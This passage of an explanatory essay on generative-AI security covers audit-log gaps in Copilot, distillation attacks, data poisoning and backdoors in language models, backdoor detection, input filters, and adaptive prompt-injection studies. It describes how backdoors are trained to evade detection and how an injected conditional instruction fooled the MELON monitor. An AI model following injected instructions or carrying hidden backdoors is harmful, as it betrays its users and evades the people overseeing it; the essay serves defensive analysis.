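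That is a strong reply for EchoLeak, but it covers only data theft. A false memory can cause a bad payment without any secret leaving the company, and an agent can do damage inside the company by deleting files or changing sales records. Some assistants also need to send information outside the company to be useful. An office assistant uses the same outgoing mail whether it sends a contract to a client or a competitor. This is why Willison warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

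### A boundary in the wrong place

Browsers already separate websites well through the same-origin policy, which normally stops a script on one site from reading a user's data on another. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how AI browsers undermine this separation. The agent has tools to read pages, open files and send requests, and each tool moves data between zones with different levels of trust. The agent can therefore move data between sites even though the policy still restricts scripts.

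Something similar happened in Copilot. The company's perimeter was intact, and so was the check that employees could read only their own documents. But the attacker's email was inside both the perimeter and the user's account as soon as it reached the mailbox, and Copilot put it in the same context as the company's secrets. Stopping the attack required a boundary between the email and the documents, and another between Copilot's answer and the browser.

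An attack can therefore do harm without breaching the company's perimeter or the user's login. The assumption that harm requires breaching a boundary is closer to the truth if it covers every trust boundary inside the application, but designers first have to find those boundaries and decide how to enforce them. Ordinary code can enforce the boundary between the answer and the browser, for example by refusing to load any image that the model has added. The boundary between the email and the documents is harder to enforce, because the model cannot reliably keep them apart once both are in the context. An application could exclude outsiders' email from any answer that draws on confidential files, but then an employee could not ask Copilot to compare a client's latest email with the draft contract.

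## Attacks that leave few recognisable traces

After an ordinary intrusion, investigators search computers for malware, check login records for an unfamiliar country or device, and look for changed settings, such as a new rule that forwards an executive's mail. Some of these checks also work for AI assistants. In a sample record from Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a user signed in to Copilot with a second proof of identity, but from a device the company did not manage.

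Such clues help when an attacker has broken in or borrowed someone's account. An attack on a generative model may produce none of them, and investigators can then face three different situations:

- No record exists. The system did something and never wrote it down.
- A record exists but looks normal. Every entry could have come from an honest user.
- A record exists but does not reveal the cause. Investigators can see what the model did, but not why.

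Better logging can supply a missing record, but it helps much less when the company has a complete record and nobody can recognise the attack in it.

### The missing Copilot entries

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, the employer's audit log should show that Copilot opened the file on the employee's behalf. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who worked at the security training company Pistachio, noticed that the log sometimes omitted this access. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman could cause the omission just by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer, and he still received the summary.

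An employee about to join a competitor could have used this trick to collect documents unnoticed. The gap could also appear by accident. Korman found it while testing a product that relied on the log, and later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and fixed it in August. It assigned no CVE number because customers had nothing to install, and told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test of the fix in which the log listed the files even though the prompt asked for no links.

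Accounts differ on how much was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty and heise online's *AI assistant* mentions an empty entry, while Office 365 for IT Pros describes an entry that lacked the file's name. An investigator with that last kind of entry would know that the employee had used Copilot, but not which document it had opened. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes that nobody had reported direct harm, but this is weak reassurance because a company that lost documents this way would also lack the best evidence of it.

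A conventional file server logs every file it opens, regardless of how the user words the request. In this incident the wording changed the log, which suggests that Copilot recorded the files its answer linked to instead of the files it had fetched. This is a design error, and the conventional fix is to have the program that fetches a file also write the log entry. The incident is a good reason to test the logs of AI products, though it is weak evidence that they need a separate threat model.

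### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can copy many of a model's abilities without stealing the file that contains it. The competitor sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. AI companies call this distillation and routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes an attack when someone uses it on another company's model without permission.

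In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude in this way. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look strange for one busy programmer.

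The individual prompts did not look strange. In an example based on the real prompts, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete reasoning. Anthropic recognised the attack when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times.

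To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. The metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

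This account comes from one side, Anthropic, which competes with the three developers and used the same announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

If the account is right, the attack left evidence, and much of it was familiar. Groups of accounts shared payment details, for example, which banks also look for. But only the provider could see the pattern across accounts, and the copiers had tried to obscure it. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The campaigns that Anthropic caught don't show how many smaller ones it missed.

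### Secrets in ordinary answers

Models memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes extract them by typing the beginning of a document and letting the model continue. If the training data included a customer list, the continuation might contain a real name and address. In research on backdoors, Microsoft (2026) poisoned models and then prompted them with just the formatting markers that normally surround a chat message. The models responded with fragments of the poisoned training examples.

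A log of a training-data extraction attack would contain a prompt and the model's output. To recognise the output as a leak, an investigator would have to compare it with the training data, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually cannot do. If the attacker has downloaded the model, the extraction happens on the attacker's own computer and the developer has no record of it.

Secrets in a model's context can leak more subtly. *Generative AI Security* advised companies to assume that a model trained on secrets will reveal them, and *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to extend that caution to the context. Its experiments showed that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless answers to other questions carry a little information about the secret. An attacking model trained to exploit this recovered full US Social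 Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Someone who read every line of those conversations might find nothing that looked like a Social Security number, and a filter that searches answers for secrets would have the same problem. The surest protection is to keep the number out of the context unless the task needs it.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. An attacker can use it to install a backdoor. If a backdoored office assistant forwarded a contract whenever an email contained a certain phrase, the log might contain the email, the file search and the outgoing message. It would contain nothing about the person who planted the behaviour, perhaps a year earlier and at another company.

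Malware scanners are not much help in finding backdoors in a model's weights. Microsoft distinguishes this kind of tampering from tampering with the code that runs the model, which scanners can often find. A backdoor in the weights consists of slight changes to the numbers in a file that holds billions of them.

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reports a test of that assumption. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data.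 Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then random words and symbols.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

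The gibberish was easy to measure but would do limited harm. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues taught one model to switch from English to German, and used poisoned fine-tuning data to make others answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test complicated behaviour, such as an agent stealing files, or whether a backdoor planted during initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

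*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) fills part of this gap by testing backdoors planted in models that write commands for a computer. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the backdoors survived three later stages of training on clean data, and the models rarely, if ever, misbehaved on ordinary requests. But the poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than 250 documents would be of a 13-billion-parameter model's training data, and the attack worked much less well when the poisoned documents were written in a different way. These experiments don't show that a few hundred web pages could plant a harmful agent backdoor in a leading commercial model.

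Anthropic regards poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to choose their documents before defenders examine the data and the finished model. It also argues that attackers find it harder to get text into the training data than to write enough of it, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. A developer can reasonably take comfort from this, but a customer who downloads a finished model usually gets the weights without the training data and has to look for a backdoor in the weights.

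### What theory says about finding backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a customer could always find a backdoor by looking hard enough. They imagine a bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a program to approve loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. The researchers prove that the firm can hide this backdoor in two settings.

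Suppose a bank hires a firm to build a classifier that decides applications, and the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that the firm can put a backdoor in any such classifier, assuming only that secure digital signatures exist. To use the backdoor, the firm alters digits in an application so that they carry a digital signature, which the program checks. Without the firm's secret key, nobody can forge the signature, and no efficient method can find even one application on which the original and backdoored programs disagree.

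If the bank can inspect the weights and the training data, the proof covers two simple kinds of model, those trained with random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The firm runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient method can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For single-layer networks, the problem is to find a hidden group in a random network of connections.

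Both proofs are about a dishonest firm that controls the training, not about poisoned language models. Someone who posts poisoned web pages controls only some of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoning could pass their stricter test, because existing methods can detect statistical traces of it.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extended the result to many networks with more layers. Their backdoor gives its owner pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, and even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect it. However, the first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, unlike in ordinary language models, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, with the lattice-based backdoor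 from 2022, someone without the key could fool the model at least as well as the backdoor's owner.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging proof for backdoors that come only from poisoned data. An attacker who can only poison the data has to teach the model the trigger rule through training examples. A defender who has the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

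Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

The proof holds only if the defender has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and there may be none before the first incident. Kaneko expects these examples to come from testers who attack the model or from investigations after an incident. A company that keeps its prompts would therefore have a much better chance of working out the rule than one that deletes them.

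### New ways to find backdoors

Three detection methods published in 2026 need no examples of the trigger. One, a scanner that Microsoft announced in February, gets a model to repeat memorised fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones.

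*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with a clean one trained to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models thousands of new prompts and look for those on which the two differ most. In one case the backdoor responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter, and prompts that only came close to the trigger also stood out.

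*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned version and measures how strongly the changes affect each word or part of a word. Harmless fine-tuning produces many of the same changes, so the method also compares the suspect model with several clean fine-tuned models.

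| Method | What the defender needs | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The suspect's weights | Found 36 of 41 poisoned models | Works best when the trigger always produces the same output |
| Imitation by a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The suspect's weights and a clean public model | Ranked prompts related to the trigger far above chance in all eight backdoored models | Needs test prompts that come close to the trigger |
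| Reading the weights (Khilar) | The suspect, its original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | An attacker who knows the method can hide the trigger |

These results are promising, but the tests covered models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Haselhorst and colleagues also included some test prompts that they knew were close to the triggers, so a defender without such prompts might do worse. They found only weak signs of memorisation in a model they had poisoned themselves, so the Microsoft scanner might miss some backdoors. All three methods need the model's weights, so a customer who rents a model online cannot use them and has to rely on the provider.

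Attackers can also try to train a backdoored model to avoid detection. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this, it weakened the backdoor. In Khilar's work, however, the attacker penalised the model during training for the changes that the detection method looks for. The method then found no triggers, and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

Finding a trigger does not remove the behaviour it causes. Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that, in models whose trigger made them switch languages, some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the response, although suppressing certain other features did stop the switching. A company that finds a backdoor is therefore safer replacing the model than trying to repair it.

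### What logs can add

A defender of conventional security could reply that AI systems leave more evidence than most software. A model service can store every prompt, output and tool call, while a word processor does not normally record every sentence someone types.

Skilled conventional attackers also hide by deleting logs, signing in with stolen passwords and using a computer's own administration tools so that they look like staff. The assumption that a breach leaves recognisable evidence has therefore always depended partly on how computers work and partly on attackers making mistakes.

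This reply is strong where the problem is a missing record, and fairly strong for distillation, where the provider's own data exposed the campaigns. It is weaker for backdoors. A log can show that a model behaved strangely after a certain phrase, but not who planted that connection, because that happened during training.

David C of the NCSC advises developers to work out in advance what normal activity looks like and to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean recording the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools and other programs. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. That would help against someone experimenting on the company's own system, but not against an attacker who had practised on a separate copy of the same product.

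Logs also have to be kept long enough to trace attacks that stay dormant. Microsoft records Copilot activity automatically where auditing is on, and keeps its pay-as-you-go logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days. A backdoor or a false memory could stay dormant for longer than that. Chat histories are an unreliable substitute. Pistachio could not show an example of an accidental gap in the audit log because Copilot had shortened the old conversation.

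### Privacy and legal costs

People tell assistants things they would not put in a shared document, including medical problems and complaints about their managers. Splunk warns that putting the text of these conversations in a general audit log would be a major violation of privacy, because any administrator with access could read it. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could also search the log for company secrets. If the assistant reads confidential files, a complete log of its activity is also confidential, and probably one of the most valuable files in the company.

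A company can reduce this risk by storing the basic facts, such as the time, the user and the files opened, apart from the full text of each conversation. The security team would see the basic facts every day but need separate approval to read the text. However, the team can recognise the attacks that look most normal only from the text, if at all.

Records can also create legal risks. Office 365 for IT Pros describes three ways to retrieve details of Copilot conversations. It also relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if the records show Copilot opened a file while looking for an answer, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file, even if the user never saw it. Some companies may therefore prefer to keep fewer records than their investigators would like.

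### Replaying what a model did

An investigator can often reproduce an ordinary program's mistake by running it again on the same input. But a language model's software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt may lead to a theft one time and a harmless summary the next. To repeat a run exactly, the investigator needs the whole context and the same model version, settings and random numbers. Kaneko notes that whoever controls the system can reproduce the random numbers. But a company that rents its model usually does not control the system, and the provider may since have replaced the model. If the model was working as an agent, the mailbox and web pages it read may also have changed.

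Investigators can still learn a lot by rerunning an incident many times, even if the reruns are inexact, as the researchers who studied Mythos 5 did. After a contract theft, a company could run the assistant in a safe copy of the mailbox 50 times with the competitor's email and 50 times without it. If the assistant sends the contract only when the email is present, the email is almost certainly part of the cause.

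That experiment would not show whether the email contained an injected instruction or a backdoor trigger. Investigators could remove one sentence at a time to find the words that made the model send the contract, and then give the same email to an unrelated model. If that model also sends the contract, the email probably works as an ordinary instruction. If only the company's model sends it, and those words contain no request, a backdoor becomes much more likely.

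## What input filters, patches and tests can and cannot guarantee

Replaying an incident can show how a contract leaked but can't undo the leak, so companies also try to stop attacks in advance. They often do this by building a new perimeter around the model, with filters on its inputs and outputs. When attacks get through, the developer retrains the model.

### How a classifier screens text

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as "attack" and "harmless". An input classifier reads a prompt or an incoming email before the main model does, and an output classifier reads the main model's answer before it reaches the user or a tool. Developers train both on examples of each category. The classifier gives each new text a score, and the application blocks text that scores above a chosen threshold.

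No filter threshold blocks every attack and lets every legitimate message through. Suppose an office assistant reads 10,000 emails a day, ten of which contain injections. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails would block nine attacks and about 100 legitimate emails. A lower threshold might catch the tenth attack, but it would also block more legitimate emails.

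Claude Fable 5's safeguards against misuse show this trade-off in a real product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a query touches on certain topics, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Its successor, Fable 5.1, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests also happened on the fallback model. A filter that hands suspicious requests to another model is therefore only as safe as that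 model.

Even experts can disagree about whether a filter has failed. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic did not consider this a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### The Generative Application Firewall

Zhu and colleagues suggested an "AI firewall" in 2024. In January 2026, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues proposed a fuller version in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*. They work at Neural Trust, a security vendor, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

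A network firewall checks addresses and connections. A web application firewall checks web requests for patterns typical of attacks, such as SQL injection. A request for bomb-making instructions, worded as a role-play, can pass both because it is a valid web request with no malicious code. The GAF would sit between the user and the application and also check what the request means. For agents, it would inspect each tool call and filter what the tool returns.

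| Layer | What it checks | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The number of requests and where they come from | Mostly fixed rules |
| Access | Who the user is and which tools they may use | Mostly fixed rules |
| Syntactic | Formats, encodings and code hidden in text | Mostly fixed rules |
| Semantic | The meaning of a single prompt | Classifiers or patterns |
| Context | The whole conversation and how it develops | Often another language model |

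The context layer is meant for attacks that build up over several harmless-looking messages. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues argue that a web application firewall would miss these because it judges each request separately. The GAF could also stop an answer partway, or remove a leaked phone number and let the rest of the answer through. A company with many chatbots could set its rules in one place.

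The network and access layers are mostly conventional security applied to a new kind of application. They can enforce a limit of ten requests a minute however someone words the requests. The semantic and context layers offer the new protection, but they usually depend on a model that reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to fool that model too. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues call the context layer the hardest part to design. Their paper makes a good case for coordinating defences, but we can't tell from an architecture alone how many attacks those defences would stop.

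### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed collection of attacks against a defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack to suit the defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "adaptive" can mean either that the attacker knows how the defence works or that the attacker keeps trying and learns from each result.

The best-known adaptive study is by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used four ways of finding attacks:

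- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains another model to write attacks by rewarding it for success.
- Search keeps the most promising attacks and has a model produce variations on them.
- Human testers work by trial and error. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

Each method tries a batch of attacks, scores the results and uses the best attacks to produce the next batch. The researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to work against each defence.

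| Defences | How they work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark text, repeat the user's request or add a protective prompt | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
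| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

Some of these defences had looked excellent in static tests, where attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

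One attack that got past the Protect AI classifier looked like an ordinary office notice. It said that under a new company policy, anyone who moved a meeting had to log the change by deleting a certain file. A classifier without access to the company's policies can hardly distinguish this from a real notice, and a stricter one would block real notices too.

The attack on MELON exploited how the defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and flags a possible attack if the agent still makes the same tool calls. The attackers added an instruction telling the model to ignore their other instructions if it was summarising a file. The first run then carried out the attack, but MELON didn't flag it because the second run didn't make the same tool calls.

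Combining several classifiers did not stop the attacks, which got past all of them. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human testers, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

These percentages don't measure a criminal's chance of success. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the search attack on the classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets no such help. The benchmarks also varied, so the study can't rank the defences. But it is strong evidence that a near-zero score on a static test is a poor guide to how a defence will perform against a determined attacker.

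### Attack success rates in late 2026

Leading models now resist prompt injection much better than their predecessors, even in some adaptive tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports from Fable 5's system card that adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

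OpenAI's results depend on how the attack reaches the model. In August, attacks typed directly into GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Attacks hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. The higher rates matter more for an office assistant, since its main danger is instructions hidden in a stranger's email. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments, so a real company's risk could be higher or lower.

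Jailbreaks show a similar gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Almost all fixed tricks, such as writing the request in code, failed. Most of the jailbreaks that succeeded came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, and it usually needed only one or two rewrites.

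Comparing models from different developers is harder than comparing models from one developer. The security company Gray Swan tested the model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by replaying 85 realistic agent sessions with an injection added to each. Gray Swan had trained its attacking agent against Claude models, so the attacks might work better on Claude than on other models. Replaying one model's session on a different model can also produce odd behaviour. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive test that isolates one variable at a time, which should make the cause of a difference easier to identify.

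These figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next models on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

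1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail. With *p* = 0.5% and 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. A defence that stops 99.5% of attempts would therefore probably fail against an attacker who tries 200 times.

Other assumptions give very different results:

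| Assumption | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 200 independent attempts | 63% |
| A rate limit stops the attacker after 10 attempts | 5% |
| Each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that the company notices and blocks the attacker | 9% |
| One assistant in 200 falls to every attempt and the others never do | 0.5% |

The last row is an extreme case of correlated attempts. On average, 0.5% of attempts still succeed, but repeating an attack on the same assistant does not improve the attacker's chance of success.

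Real attempts are neither fully independent nor perfectly correlated. VentureBeat reported that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced, when it operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, ten would give an 86% chance of at least one success, and 200 would make it almost certain. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

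Adaptive attackers can also raise their chance of success, because each failure may teach them something. Rate limits and thresholds for repeated jailbreaks, both of which the GAF includes, slow this learning and make it easier to notice. They help much less if the attacker practises on a private account with the same product and then sends the victim a single email that works.

An attacker can also send that email to hundreds of companies. Each company would see only one attempt, so its rate limits would not stop the attack. If the companies all use the same assistant with similar settings, the email may work at many of them. The low success rate that a developer reports is an average over attacks, so it provides little reassurance once someone has found an attack that works.

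### Patching a model

A programmer who finds that a web form accepts SQL commands may be able to fix it with a few lines of code. Other programmers can read the change, see which inputs it affects and run the existing tests to check that the rest of the program still works. A company can repair the software around a model in the same way, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

Developers can also retrain the model on examples of a successful attack and reward it for ignoring them, but no line of code then blocks that attack. They have to infer from tests whether the model has learned to ignore the general trick or only the wordings they showed it. The same weights serve many tasks, so developers also have to check whether the model still does its normal work.

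PIPETTE, published in November 2026, describes an experiment in which two automated tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, attacked small models on 560 practice tasks. Against one of the models, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them with three kinds of attack they had not seen in training.

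The agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The worst of the three attacks hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the agent trained on the smaller collection. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method, which trains the model to copy recorded examples of correct behaviour.

| Model and training | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
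|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for success | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for success | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying examples | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying examples | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. For Llama, the two collections were also almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). The evidence that more attacks can produce a weaker agent therefore comes mainly from the first row. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

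According to He and colleagues, a tool that discovers one good trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, tends to reuse it in different words. Both tools had measures to encourage variety, but these rewarded new wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A developer who trains an agent on thousands of such attacks may therefore fix only one weakness.

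To test this, the researchers sorted successful attacks by strategy and measured how well those strategies explained attacks from another source. For both tools, the score stopped rising early. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards an attacking model when it succeeds with a strategy that earlier attacks do not explain. PIPETTE kept finding new strategies for longer. Its scores on the two models reached about 0.60 and 0.77 out of 1, compared with about 0.20 and 0.35 for RL-Hammer.

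Agents trained with PIPETTE stopped nearly all static attacks. Attackers who could keep revising their injections, with around 250 attempts per task, still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The training is a large improvement, but it does not guarantee that an attack will fail.

Retraining can also damage useful behaviour. When not under attack, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before it was trained on the two older tools' attacks and between 15% and 30% afterwards, depending on the attacks and the training method. He et al. suggest that a model can learn to give up whenever a document contains something that sounds like a command. PIPETTE mostly avoids this, and the version of Qwen3-4B trained with it completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

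Much larger commercial models also improve unevenly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But in tests without the public product's extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, and it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In long conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it handled requests about tracking people worse.

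A company that switches to a new version should therefore repeat all its security tests, including those for problems it thought it had solved. It should also add new attacks each time. If developers train and test a model on the same fixed set of attacks, a perfect score may mean only that the model has learned those attacks.

### When a statistical defence is good enough

Defenders of filters can reply that conventional security also uses many statistical defences. Spam filters and malware scanners miss some of their targets, and spammers and malware writers adapt to them, but hardly any company would turn these tools off.

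AI filters are useful even though they can't stop every attack. Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, and classifiers are fairly easy to install. Stopping most crude attacks also leaves the security team fewer incidents to investigate. But filters offer much weaker protection than encryption. Someone could guess an encryption key, but the chance is so small that billions of guesses make no practical difference. If an attack gets past a filter 0.5% of the time, a few hundred attempts may well be enough.

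Spam filters are a weaker comparison when nobody checks what gets through. A person usually sees a spam message and deletes it, but an agent may act on a malicious email before anyone has read it. People fall for phishing emails too. Companies accept that some will get through, and they use least privilege and separation of duties to limit the harm one deceived employee can do.

A residual rate of successful attacks is easiest to tolerate when each success does little harm, when staff can notice and reverse it, and when the attacker can't try many times. A company that faces 1,000 attacks a year, of which 0.5% succeed, should expect about five successes. These hardly matter if its AI assistant only sorts email into folders, but if the assistant can send contracts to anyone, five leaks could cost the company far more than the assistant saves. In that case, the company would also need a deterministic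 control, such as a rule in ordinary code that holds any message to a new outside address until an employee approves it.

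## Extending access control to models and agents

Many people who want to extend conventional security to generative AI assume that attackers will sometimes mislead the model, so they use ordinary code outside it to limit the harm it can then do. For example, a rule that holds outgoing messages for approval still works after the model has followed instructions in a malicious email.

The NCSC advises designers to concentrate on such safeguards rather than rely on keeping malicious text away from the model. In the worst case, a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. The designer of an office assistant would therefore plan as if the competitor had direct access to the employee's mailbox and the shared folder.

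### Two rules for limiting an assistant

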